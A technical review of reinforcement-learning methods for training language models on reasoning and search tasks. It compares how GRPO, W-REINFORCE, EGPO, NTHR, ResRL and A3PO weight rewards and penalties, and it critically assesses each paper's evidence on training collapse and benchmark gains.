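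*When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) introduces ASPO, which keeps GRPO's penalties but changes its rewards. Multiplying by the importance-sampling ratio works reasonably well for failures, because the penalty weakens as the token becomes less likely. For successes, it gives the most weight to tokens that have already gained probability, an imbalance the paper links to entropy collapse and repetitive outputs. ASPO therefore uses the inverse of the ratio for successes, so a token in a correct response that has lost half its probability gets a weight of 2 rather than 0.5. Any improvement from ASPO is evidence about how to reward successes and doesn't show that penalties on failures cause instability.

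*ASymPO* (2026) deals with asynchronous training in which the program has no record of the older model's probabilities, so it can't compute or clip ratios. GRPO's advantages still add up to zero, but the loss multiplies each advantage by the response's average negative log-probability, which can differ between successes and failures. If it were 0.2 for the successes and 0.6 for the failures, the failures would contribute three times as much to the loss. *ASymPO* attributes the instability to this imbalance. Here a larger loss goes with a larger gradient, because the push on a token's logit is also larger when the token is unlikely, although the size of a loss doesn't generally determine the size of its gradient.

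### Collapse in search agents

Training can also collapse when clipping is used and the samples are nearly fresh. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* used GRPO to train models to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. The model wrote a query, read three retrieved passages, and then either searched again or answered. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B were trained with five sampled responses per question, a clip range of 0.2 and a small KL penalty. All four models collapsed within 300 steps, with the reward falling to zero.

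In the run that the researchers examined most closely, the probability of correct responses at first barely changed while the reward rose. This is the lazy likelihood displacement (LLD) that Deng and colleagues had found in mathematics. Between about steps 60 and 120, the probability fell slowly while the reward kept rising. After step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large and the reward began to fall. Entropy also surged before the collapse, although responses did not get longer and the model did not search more often.

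The researchers repeated Deng and colleagues' one-step test at several points in training, using questions from the first 50 in the training set. By steps 120 to 140, the update made the correct responses less likely on more than half the questions.

Their theorem extends Deng and colleagues' score to responses that include several searches. Under the theorem, failed responses can lower the probability of correct ones under two conditions: the model assigns the failed responses low probability, and their hidden states resemble those of the correct ones.

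Search makes both conditions more common. By step 140, the first query in about 60% of failed responses retrieved the same documents as the first query in a correct response. GRPO penalised those useful queries because the responses failed later. In one pair of responses about a rugby league final, the queries were nearly the same and the retrieved passages matched. One response answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other "North Queensland", which the checker marked wrong. The retrieved passages also differ from text the model would write itself, and the model assigned lower probabilities to its own responses as the number of searches grew.

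The researchers call the result a "death spiral", in which penalties make responses less likely, unlikely responses produce larger prediction errors, and these errors make the next penalties more damaging. Fresh sampling normally protects a rare response from penalties because the model seldom produces it. This protection fails when probability has spread over a huge number of responses, because each one is then unlikely and almost every failure the model samples will contain unlikely tokens.

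### A regulariser that stops probabilities falling

The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a cost when a response that training should not discourage becomes less likely. It applies to responses with an advantage of zero or more, and treats each query or answer in them as a separate action. If $\Delta_k$ is the fall in the log-probability of token $k$ since the previous version of the model, the cost of an action is

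$$\lambda \sum_k \max(0, \Delta_k) \quad \text{if } \sum_k \Delta_k > 0, \text{ and otherwise } 0$$

before averaging over the tokens in the batch. Suppose one token in a query loses 0.3 and two others gain 0.1 each. The query as a whole has become less likely, so the cost is $0.3\lambda$. If the two gains were 0.2 each, there would be no cost.

With $\lambda = 0.01$, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct collapsed at about step 220 instead of step 200. With $\lambda = 0.2$, training was stable for the 500 steps plotted. The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers across seven sets of questions.

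| Model | GRPO, best version before collapse | PPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 31.2 | 30.3 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.6 | 32.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 35.0 | 43.1 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6 | 38.5 | 48.3 |

The GRPO and PPO scores come from an earlier project, Search-R1, whose set-up the researchers followed. Some of the gain over GRPO may reflect longer training, since a run that doesn't collapse can continue. On Qwen2.5-3B-Base, the model still searched only once per question. A variant that reduced the penalty on answer tokens raised the average to more than two searches and the score to 44.0%.

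### How firmly the evidence ties collapse to penalties

The experiment by Le Roux and colleagues is the strongest evidence that penalties can cause a collapse, because plain REINFORCE and TOPR differed only in how they treated failures. But it tested an extreme case, in which the model trained on one fixed set of old samples without clipping or a KL penalty.

Zhu and colleagues' comparison of long NSR runs with Weighted-REINFORCE is weaker evidence, because performance did not decline under Weighted-REINFORCE even though it kept the full penalty. The comparison suggests that penalties become harmful when nothing reinforces correct answers, but it doesn't show that they are harmful in general.

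For search agents, the evidence that penalties cause the collapse is mainly correlational. Failed responses became less likely than correct ones after about step 80, they increasingly began with the same useful queries, and the collapse followed. LLDS prevents the collapse by preventing falls in probability, but it would do so whatever caused the falls. The researchers compared GRPO with and without LLDS, but they didn't test it without the penalty on failures. PPO also penalises failures, and it tends to be more stable on these tasks, so penalties can't be the whole explanation. Setting the negative advantages to zero for a full training run would be a more direct test.

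*Stable Asynchrony* gives another account of collapse, one that doesn't distinguish between successes and failures. It reports that unstable gradients and a low effective sample size reliably predict collapse in asynchronous training. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted samples a batch is worth. If one sample out of 100 has an importance ratio of 100 and the others have a ratio of 1, the batch is worth only about four samples. The paper's method lowers the learning rate when this number is small. The prediction is again a correlation, and a single sample with a huge ratio could be a success or a failure. PPO's upper clip limit would remove that sample from the update only if it were a success.

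## How much weight to give failures against successes

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, models trained only on failures got worse over long runs, but adding a small reward for successes prevented the decline. Any method that trains on both successes and failures has to balance them, and GRPO does this automatically through the way it normalises rewards.

### The balance built into GRPO

In a mixed GRPO group, the failures together weigh exactly as much as the successes, as they did in the egg problem. If $c$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, the total weight on each side is

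$$\sqrt{c\,(G-c)}$$

With eight rollouts, a problem's weight is 4 when four are correct and 2.65 when one or seven are. Problems that the model solves about half the time therefore get the most weight.

REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 gives every rollout the same weight, so the balance between failures and successes depends on the difficulty of the problem. If a problem produces two successes and six failures, the failures weigh three times as much in total as the successes, but if the counts are swapped, they weigh a third as much.

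These totals overstate how much the model learns from the more common outcome. Penalising one failed response raises the probability of other failed responses as well as correct ones, so penalties on different failures partly cancel. Because the exact gradients of PSR and NSR are equal, successes and failures each contribute half of REINFORCE's expected update at any success rate. In GRPO, the failures' share of the expected update equals the success rate, as in the SynLogic calculation.

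### Scaling down the reward for successes

Weighted-REINFORCE, or W-REINFORCE, adds the two losses from the split objective after multiplying the one for successes by a factor $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{W-REINFORCE}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}}$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary REINFORCE, and setting it to 0 gives NSR. Zhu and colleagues used 0.1, so a correct response gets a tenth of the weight of a failed one. If a share $P$ of the rollouts are correct, the ratio of total failure weight to total success weight is

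$$\frac{1-P}{0.1\,P}$$

If each success gets a tenth of the weight of each failure, the total weight on failures is 30 times the total on successes when a quarter of the rollouts are correct, and about 3.3 times when three quarters are. The balance shifts towards successes as the model improves, and above a success rate of about 91% the successes weigh more in total than the failures.

The table compares NSR and W-REINFORCE on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving the percentage of problems solved.

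| Benchmark | Attempts | NSR | W-REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1 | 75.7 | 76.6 |
| MATH | 64 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| MATH | 256 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 64 | 40.2 | 40.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| AMC23 | 1 | 60.9 | 62.0 |
| AMC23 | 64 | 94.5 | 95.2 |
| AMC23 | 256 | 100.0 | 97.5 |

W-REINFORCE did slightly better than NSR with one attempt on all three benchmarks, and on MATH it matched PPO, the best of the other methods. With 256 attempts, it solved one more AIME problem than NSR, one fewer AMC23 problem and about ten fewer of the 5,000 MATH problems. The two methods are therefore nearly equal at large $k$, where NSR already had most of W-REINFORCE's advantage over PPO and GRPO.

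W-REINFORCE has the highest MATH score at every $k$ up to 64, as Zhu and colleagues point out, but it ties with PPO at one attempt and with NSR at 16, 32 and 64. At 2, 4 and 8 attempts, its lead over the next best method is at most 0.2 points. The comparison also has no run with $\lambda = 1$, which is ordinary REINFORCE, so it doesn't show whether scaling down the reward for successes helped.

### Why a small reward for successes can be enough

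The exact gradients of PSR and NSR are equal, so that of W-REINFORCE points in the same direction and is 1.1 times as large. Failures supply ten elevenths of the expected update at any success rate. Changing $\lambda$ therefore affects the update's size and noise, but not its expected direction.

The noise matters most on problems that the model has mastered, where PSR causes a random walk between correct answers. Weighting each success by 0.1 makes the steps ten times smaller, so the model takes about a hundred times as many draws to settle on one answer. In the earlier example, it would need roughly 580,000 draws instead of 5,800. This could explain how W-REINFORCE keeps nearly all of NSR's variety even though it also trains on successes. The calculation assumes plain gradient descent, and an optimiser that rescales updates could reduce the number of draws considerably.

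A small reward also reinforces a rare correct solution directly, which penalties can't do. Even a tenth of the usual weight may be enough to keep correct solutions from becoming less likely during a long run, though Zhu and colleagues did not test how small this weight, $\lambda$, could be.

### A sweep of different weights

Tang and colleagues varied the balance more systematically on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, multiplying the advantages of either successes or failures by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 and leaving the other unchanged. Extra weight on successes made the training reward rise faster, but entropy fell and responses got shorter. Extra weight on failures had the opposite effects.

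They found that the ratio between the two weights matters more than their absolute size. Doubling the weight of successes, for example, had much the same effect as halving the weight of failures. Their optimiser, AdamW, largely explains this. They used no KL penalty or entropy bonus, so doubling both weights doubles the gradient. AdamW divides the gradient by its typical recent size, which cancels the doubling. Two runs with the same ratio should therefore differ mostly by chance.

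The best ratio on the test problems was 0.5, meaning that the multiplier on advantages was half as large for successes as for failures. Tang and colleagues show this result only as curves for one model, so it is better evidence that giving failures moderately more weight can help than that 0.5 is the right setting.

This 0.5 and Zhu and colleagues' 0.1 scale different quantities. Tang and colleagues scaled advantages that group normalisation had already balanced, while W-REINFORCE scales raw rewards. The table shows the ratio of total failure weight to total success weight in groups of eight.

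| Correct out of 8 | GRPO | GRPO with a success-to-failure ratio of 0.5 | W-REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No update | No update | Failures only |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 70 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 7 | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 8 | No update | No update | Successes only |

The two settings differ most on hard problems. When two of eight rollouts are correct, Tang and colleagues' best setting gives each success 1.5 times the weight of each failure, while W-REINFORCE gives it 0.1 times the weight. When six are correct, the ratios are 0.17 and 0.1. They would be equal at a success rate of about 83%.

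Tang and colleagues also found that giving failures more weight further widened the gap between the token probabilities computed by the rollout software and those computed by the training software, which can destabilise training.

### Later tests of W-REINFORCE

Tang and colleagues also compared W-REINFORCE with DAPO. Lin and colleagues compared W-REINFORCE with GRPO in their paper on ResRL, a method that reduces the penalty on tokens that failed answers share with correct ones. They label it "NSR", although it trains on successes too. The table gives average benchmark scores in percent. The two teams' scores are not comparable.

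| Tested by | Model | Standard method | W-REINFORCE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO, 36.3 | 37.4 | +1.1 |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO, 44.1 | 45.3 | +1.2 |
| Tang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DAPO, 60.1 | 60.9 | +0.8 |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO, 35.9 | 47.5 | +11.6 |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | GRPO, 53.1 | 52.1 | −1.0 |
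| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GRPO, 56.2 | 61.9 | +5.7 |

W-REINFORCE won five of the six comparisons. The result on Qwen3-8B-Base is the most informative, because NSR alone had made this model produce garbled text. Adding a reward for successes seems to have prevented that.

The size of the benefit is much less certain. Tang and colleagues' margins are about a point, and the spreads they report for the averages are 0.5 to 0.8 points. They tested each model every five steps on the same five benchmarks used in the results, and reported the version with the highest average score. Over 300 steps, that is the best of about 60 versions. This selection inflates every method's score and may favour methods whose scores fluctuate more.

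The margins in Lin and colleagues' tests range from −1.0 to +11.6 and don't rise or fall steadily with model size. The weight on successes alone is unlikely to explain such large differences.

Tang and colleagues also measure only average accuracy, not whether the model can solve a problem at least once in many attempts. The evidence that W-REINFORCE preserves pass@256 comes from Zhu and colleagues' original experiment.

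### Weights that change during training

The best balance may change during training. Zhu and colleagues suggested beginning with NSR and then switching to ordinary training, and *EAPO* adapts the weights as training goes on. Tang and colleagues' method, A3PO, starts by doubling the advantages of the least likely 20% of tokens in successes and the most likely 20% in failures. Both changes raise entropy. The multiplier then falls by 0.005 per step, so the extra weight disappears after 200 steps.

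A3PO's average scores were 2.5 to 3.4 points higher than W-REINFORCE's across the three models, although Tang and colleagues chose the reported versions in the same way. On Qwen3-8B-Base, keeping the extra weight throughout training lowered the average over three mathematics benchmarks from 53.2% to 51.8%. Most of the loss came from AIME 2025, where the score fell from 30.4% to 27.1%, while the other two benchmarks changed by less than half a point. The evidence for phasing out the extra weight therefore comes mostly from the 30 problems in AIME 2025.

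### Which side determines the direction of the update

A gradient analysis in *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (June 2026) seems to support giving failures more weight. It compared GRPO's full gradient with the part from negative-advantage tokens and the part from positive-advantage tokens. The negative part aligned more closely with the full gradient, at an average angle of 28.0 degrees compared with 40.5 for the positive part. The paper concludes that correcting errors largely determines the direction of learning.

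These angles measure how closely the strongest directions in two gradients line up. A layer's gradient is a large table of numbers, and the analysis finds the 128 directions in which each table is strongest, then compares the two sets. An angle of 0 degrees means that the two sets span the same space, and 90 degrees means that they have nothing in common. Reversing a gradient leaves these directions unchanged, so an update and its exact opposite would have an angle of 0 degrees here, although the ordinary angle between them is 180 degrees.

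The sizes of the gradients could support the opposite conclusion. The positive part was 122% as large as the full gradient, and the negative part was 92% as large. If the two parts add up to the full gradient, the law of cosines puts the positive part at an ordinary angle of about 48 degrees to the full gradient and the negative part at about 79 degrees. This calculation fails if the software averaged each part over its own tokens, because the parts would then need different weights to add up to the full gradient.

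The analysis therefore shows that penalties and the full update change similar parts of each layer. It doesn't show that penalties push the model in the same direction as the full update, or that they raise accuracy more than rewards do. The exact gradients of PSR and NSR have the same direction for any one problem, so a difference between their updates could also come from noise, clipping or the number of tokens in the successful and failed answers. Training with different weights on rewards and penalties and measuring accuracy is a more direct test.

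### Groups with no correct response

On hard problems, every rollout in a group often fails. GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, whatever the multiplier, whereas NSR penalises every rollout in it.

Penalising every response in these groups has a clear mathematical purpose. Suppose training gives each of $G$ fresh rollouts an advantage of −1 if they all fail, and makes no update otherwise. The expected update is then

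$$-\nabla (1-P)^G = \nabla\big(1-(1-P)^G\big)$$

The bracketed expression on the right is the chance that at least one of $G$ attempts succeeds, so the penalty directly trains the model to improve pass@$G$. This fits the overtraining experiment, in which training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256. But on the hardest problems, noise can easily outweigh the useful part of the update.

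Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Know What You Know*, apply this penalty in a method called EGPO. It uses GRPO's advantages in mixed groups, skips groups in which every response is correct, and gives every response an advantage of −1 if they are all wrong. It then multiplies each advantage by a weight that depends on how confident the model was. The confidence measure for response $i$ is its average negative log-probability per token, $\tilde{H}_i$, which is higher when the model was less sure. The starting weight is the group's average divided by the response's own value:

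$$\hat{w}_i = \frac{\text{mean}(\tilde{H}_1, \dots, \tilde{H}_G)}{\tilde{H}_i}$$

EGPO limits this weight to between 1 and 2 for correct responses and between 0.8 and 1 for failed ones. If the group's average uncertainty is 0.4, a correct response with an uncertainty of 0.2 gets a weight of 2, and a failed response with an uncertainty of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8. Confident successes therefore get a larger reward, and uncertain failures get a slightly smaller penalty, which is meant to protect exploratory attempts.

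The total penalty drops sharply when the model finds one solution. If all 16 responses fail, EGPO gives each one an advantage of −1, for a total of −16 before the confidence weights. If 15 of 16 fail, GRPO gives each failure −0.26, for a total of −3.87. The hardest problems therefore get the largest penalties, although the model may have no good alternative to its wrong answers there.

DAPO instead discards these groups. According to Zhao and colleagues, EDGE-GRPO uses the reference answer to generate corrected responses, and ERPO encourages more exploration so that fewer groups have uniform results. Using the reference answer gives the model information that a penalty can't, but it can reinforce bad reasoning that ends in the right answer.

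Zhao and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, using 16 rollouts per problem. The table gives accuracy in percent on MATH500.

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | EDGE-GRPO | EGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.2 | 69.8 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80.8 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 | 87.8 |
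| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 90.8 | 91.4 | 90.8 | 93.4 |

EGPO had the best score for all four models here, by 2.0 to 3.4 points. But Zhao and colleagues may not have tested the methods equally thoroughly. They say that every score is an average over eight trials, yet all of EGPO's scores on MATH500 and AIME 2024 correspond to a whole number of solved problems. This would be very unlikely if they were averages over eight trials, and several of the other methods' scores don't correspond to whole numbers.

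They also changed parts of EGPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to see which ones mattered. The printed average for the full method is 65.97%, but its three scores average 64.99%, so the averages below are recalculated.

| Version | MATH500 | Minerva | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EGPO | 76.4 | 37.1 | 81.4 | 65.0 |
| No confidence weights in all-wrong groups | 72.0 | 34.6 | 79.7 | 62.1 |
| Same weight limits for successes and failures | 66.0 | 33.1 | 81.0 | 60.0 |
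| Weights rescaled to average 1 after applying the limits | 81.1 | 35.3 | 80.3 | 65.5 |

With the corrected average, rescaling the weights does slightly better than the full method, although Zhao and colleagues rejected rescaling partly because it didn't improve the average. Differences this small are weak evidence, because the full method's MATH500 score is 2.4 points higher here than in the main comparison, where it beat EDGE-GRPO by only 2.0 points on the same model.

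Removing the confidence weights from all-wrong groups lowered the average by 2.9 points. That drop is surprisingly large given that the weights can reduce a penalty by at most 20%, and some of the drop may be noise.

Every version kept the penalty in all-wrong groups, so the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty contributes. The most useful comparison would be ordinary GRPO with and without an advantage of −1 in these groups. It should measure pass@k as well as the single-attempt accuracy that Zhao and colleagues report, because the penalty is expected to make at least one success in a group more likely.

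The training problems may also have been too easy to test the idea well. Zhao and colleagues aimed for a set in which earlier model-written solutions were sometimes correct for 60% of the problems and always correct for the other 40%. A small model could still fail on many of them, but the set includes few of the problems where penalising all-wrong groups would matter most.

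## Reducing the penalty on tokens that correct answers share

Apart from EGPO's confidence factor and A3PO's extra weights, the weights in the previous section depend only on whether a response succeeded and on its group's success rate. A correct calculation in a failed answer therefore gets the same penalty as the mistake that follows it. Three methods vary the penalty from token to token. NTHR and ResRL reduce it for tokens that resemble those in correct responses, while A3PO adjusts it according to each token's probability.

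### NTHR: estimating the damage from each penalty

NTHR (negative token hidden reward) is the remedy that Deng and colleagues propose for lazy likelihood displacement (LLD), in which penalties on failed responses hold back correct ones. It needs a group with at least one success and one failure, along with the prediction error $e$ and hidden state $h$ at every token. For token $k'$ of failed response $j$, it computes

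$$s_{j,k'} = \sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \sum_k \langle e_{i,k}, e_{j,k'} \rangle \langle h_{i,k}, h_{j,k'} \rangle$$

This is the part of the harm in their LLD score that comes from one token. The higher it is, the more a penalty on that token should lower the probability of the group's correct responses.

The method then needs a threshold for what counts as high. It applies the same formula to the tokens of each correct response, averages the result over the response, and takes the lowest of these averages:

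$$\tau = \beta \min_{i\ \text{correct}} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_k s_{i,k}$$

Deng and colleagues describe the averages as the influence of one correct response on the others. The formula also includes each response's influence on itself, so it works when the group has only one success. They set $\beta$ to 1 and multiply the advantage of every above-threshold token in a failed response by $\eta$.

In the egg problem, suppose the only correct response has ten tokens and the model was unsure about just one of them, the minus sign in "36 − 4". The example also takes the inner product of two hidden states to be 1 at the same step and 0 otherwise. With the earlier probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for plus, minus and multiplication, the minus sign scores 0.86 against itself. If the other tokens score about zero, the average score, which is the threshold, is 0.086. When a failed response writes the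 same minus sign but goes wrong later, that token scores 0.86, above the threshold, so NTHR reduces its penalty. A plus sign there scores −0.44 and keeps the full penalty. Tokens that the model was confident about score almost nothing and also keep the full penalty, but it hardly affects them.

During training, $\eta = 2\,|0.5 - p|$, where $p$ is the group's success rate. If four of eight responses succeed, the selected tokens get no penalty. If two or six succeed, they keep half of it, and if one or seven succeed, they keep three quarters. Deng and colleagues reduce the penalty less on hard questions because a few correct responses may not be enough to select the right tokens.

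The scoring adds little computing time: on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it took 22 of the 522 seconds in a training step, or about 4%. GRPO already runs the model over each response to get the old token probabilities, and that pass also produces the hidden states. Comparing every failed token with every correct one would be slow, so the software adds up the correct tokens' contributions once and compares each failed token with the total. It also ignores vocabulary entries that appear in none of the group's responses.

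#### From one update to benchmark scores

In Deng and colleagues' one-step test, removing the penalty from the selected tokens beat ordinary GRPO on every question for all three models, while removing it from random tokens gave only modest gains. This is good evidence that the score identifies the penalties that limit how much more likely correct responses become, but the test doesn't show whether the selected tokens belong to sound reasoning.

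They then trained models in full. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Training problems | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | MATH | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 33.88 | 36.30 |

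NTHR has the higher average in every row, but the margins depend on very few problems. Each model attempted each problem once, using greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on MATH, NTHR solved five AIME problems and GRPO four, and that one extra problem accounts for most of the 0.80-point gain. On MATH500, NTHR solved five fewer problems than GRPO.

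The gain of 2.42 points on Qwen2.5-3B is similar. With NTHR, the model solved one more AIME problem and five more of the 40 AMC problems, but five fewer of the 500 MATH500 problems, and its score on the Olympiad benchmark fell from 29.9% to 26.8%. The average still rose because each AIME problem has almost 17 times the weight of a MATH500 problem.

The ablations on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B suggest that selecting tokens matters. Applying $\eta$ to every token in failed responses gave an average of 40.00, below GRPO's 41.14. The three thresholds that Deng and colleagues tried for selecting tokens gave averages between 41.50 and 41.94. But three AMC problems account for more than the drop below GRPO.

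The best formula for $\eta$ also changed with the model. Setting it to $1-p$ gave the highest average on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 42.66, but the lowest of the three NTHR settings on Qwen2.5-3B, 34.68. Setting it to $p$ did the reverse, with 40.60 on the smaller model and 36.54 on the larger one. This reversal is consistent with noise, though the models may need different settings. The results also use greedy decoding, so they don't show whether NTHR preserves pass@k.

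### ResRL: measuring distance from correct responses

ResRL, published by Lin and colleagues in May 2026, uses the same mathematics. In the model's last layer, the inner product of two tokens' gradients is the product of the two factors that NTHR uses, one for the prediction errors and one for the hidden states. ResRL estimates only the hidden-state factor and treats the prediction-error factor as an unmodelled multiplier, which avoids calculations over the vocabulary.

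They describe the hidden states of correct responses with a subspace, a small set of directions that captures most of the variation among them. The steps for each problem are:

1. Take up to 4,096 tokens from the correct responses and read their hidden states from the model's second-to-last layer. Normalise each state and subtract the average of the correct ones.
2. Find the 64 directions along which these states vary most, using a singular value decomposition, and store them as the columns of a matrix $V$.
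3. Normalise each failed token's state and subtract the same average to get $x$. Project $x$ onto the 64 directions and measure what is left over, where $d$ is the length of the hidden state:

$$R = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert x - VV^\top x \rVert^2$$

4. Turn this residual into a weight between a minimum $\xi$ and 1:

$$\omega = \xi + (1-\xi)\,\text{clamp}\left(\frac{R - q_{\text{low}}}{q_{\text{high}} - q_{\text{low}}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

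The clamp replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The limits $q_{\text{low}}$ and $q_{\text{high}}$ are quantiles of the residuals in the group's failed responses. The method multiplies the advantage of each token in a failed response by $\omega$ and that of each token in a correct response by 0.1, the factor W-REINFORCE uses for successes.

Suppose hidden states had two dimensions and correct responses varied only along the first. A token from a failed response at (4, 3) would have a residual of 3²/2 = 4.5, and one at (3, 4) would have a residual of 4²/2 = 8. With quantiles of 2 and 10 and a minimum weight of 0.2, the first token would keep 45% of its penalty and the second would keep 80%.

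Because the limits are quantiles, ResRL grades tokens relative to the others in the group. If $q_{\text{low}}$ is the 10% quantile, the lowest tenth of failed tokens always get the minimum weight, even if every failed response is nonsense, and the tokens above $q_{\text{high}}$ always keep the full penalty, even if the failed responses are nearly perfect.

Lin and colleagues prove that a large residual limits how strongly a failed token's state can align with those of correct tokens. A small residual allows strong alignment but does not ensure it, because two states can both lie in the subspace and still point in different directions. The bound also applies to the states that feed the last layer, whereas the method uses normalised and centred states from the layer before. The theory therefore motivates the weights but does not guarantee that they reduce interference.

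ResRL should need less computation than NTHR, by a factor of roughly the number of distinct tokens in the group's responses divided by 64. But NTHR took only about 4% of the time of each training step, so ResRL could not save much.

#### Results

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks and 16 attempts per problem. FlowRL trains a model to match a distribution of rewards instead of maximising the reward.

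| Model | GRPO | FlowRL | W-REINFORCE | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9 | 42.0 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.1 | 53.6 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2 | 62.1 | 61.9 | 64.7 |

The 9.4% gain over "NSR" reported in ResRL's abstract is the relative improvement over W-REINFORCE on Qwen3-4B, from 52.1 to 57.0, or 4.9 percentage points. The gains on the other two models were 1.1 and 2.8 points. On a 32-billion-parameter model, with longer responses, ResRL scored 68.3% and W-REINFORCE 64.4%.

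Lin and colleagues say that ResRL's improvements concentrate on harder problems, but this holds for only one of the two larger models. On Qwen3-4B, ResRL beat W-REINFORCE by an average of 7.3 points on the AIME and AMC competitions and 2.6 points on the other three benchmarks. On Qwen3-8B, it averaged 0.7 points lower than W-REINFORCE on the competitions and 6.3 points higher on the rest. For Qwen3-1.7B, the paper's discussion gives AIME scores of 34.9% and 29.6%, while its results table gives 26.9% and 21.3%. The printed average matches the scores in the table.

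On Qwen3-4B, ResRL also kept its lead at high numbers of attempts: its average pass@128 on the three competitions was 7.0% higher than W-REINFORCE's. On Qwen3-8B, it led up to 64 attempts but was only competitive at 128.

The results extend beyond mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, ResRL averaged 43.2%, compared with 39.5% for GRPO and 32.8% for W-REINFORCE. In ALFWorld, where a model carries out household tasks in a text simulation, ResRL succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 74.8% for GRPO. Successful and failed attempts at such tasks often begin with the same actions, so reducing the penalty on those shared actions could help. But Lin and colleagues took the ALFWorld baselines from another paper and did not include W-REINFORCE, so those scores don't isolate the effect of the projection.

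ResRL both lowers the total penalty and moves it between tokens, and even the comparisons with W-REINFORCE don't separate the two effects. If the average weight were 0.6, failures would count 40% less relative to successes than with a weight of 1, which could improve accuracy by itself. Giving every failed token that same average weight would test this. Deng and colleagues did roughly that when they applied $\eta$ to all failed tokens.

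The ablations instead vary the details of the projection. Lin and colleagues found that:

- 64 directions worked better than 8, 128 or 256.
- The second-to-last layer gave better accuracy than the last one.
- Quantile settings of 0.1 and 0.2 beat 0.3.
- Without normalising and centring the hidden states, accuracy dropped sharply and training became unstable.

They tested these settings on AIME 2024 and 2025, which also count towards the main results, so the chosen values may be partly overfitted to those 60 problems.

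They explain the number of directions by saying that 8 directions miss some of what correct responses share, while 128 or more also capture errors and leave only small residuals. However, if all the residuals shrank by the same factor, the quantiles would shrink by that factor too, and the effect would cancel out. A more likely problem is that the differences between residuals become less informative.

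### A3PO: choosing tokens by probability

A3PO, the method of Tang and colleagues, temporarily doubles the weight on unlikely tokens in correct responses and likely tokens in failed ones. It chooses these tokens using only their probabilities, without comparing failed responses with correct ones. Training already computes the probabilities, so the method adds almost no overhead.

If the model is confidently wrong in the egg problem and writes the plus sign with probability 0.9, a penalty normally lowers that token's logit by 0.1 times the step size. A3PO doubles this to 0.2 if the token is in the top fifth of its response by probability. When the model writes the correct minus sign, which has a probability of 0.05, A3PO doubles the upward push on its logit from 0.95 to 1.90 times the step size. The model therefore corrects confident mistakes and learns from rare successes faster. But A3PO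 also doubles the penalty on a correct "36" after "12 × 3 =", because it chooses which penalties to double based only on the model's confidence.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over five benchmarks, three in mathematics, one in science and one in programming.

| Model | DAPO | A3PO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.1 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.1 | 63.4 |

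On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, A3PO gained 3.4 to 5.0 points on every benchmark. Because each benchmark was run 32 times, these gains depend much less on single problems than NTHR's do, but reporting only the best-scoring versions may have inflated them.

They removed parts of the method on Qwen3-8B-Base and averaged the three mathematics benchmarks:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full A3PO | 53.2 |
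| No extra reward for unlikely tokens in successes | 50.8 |
| No extra penalty on likely tokens in failures | 50.8 |
| Neither | 48.3 |
| Both, but without fading | 51.8 |

The two halves appear to contribute equally, which is surprising because a softmax penalty barely changes the logits when the sampled token's probability is close to 1. If the most likely fifth of the tokens all had probabilities above 0.999, doubling the penalty would raise the push on each logit from less than 0.001 to less than 0.002 times the step size. A long response has many such tokens and they share parameters, so these pushes could add up, but the ablation doesn't test this.

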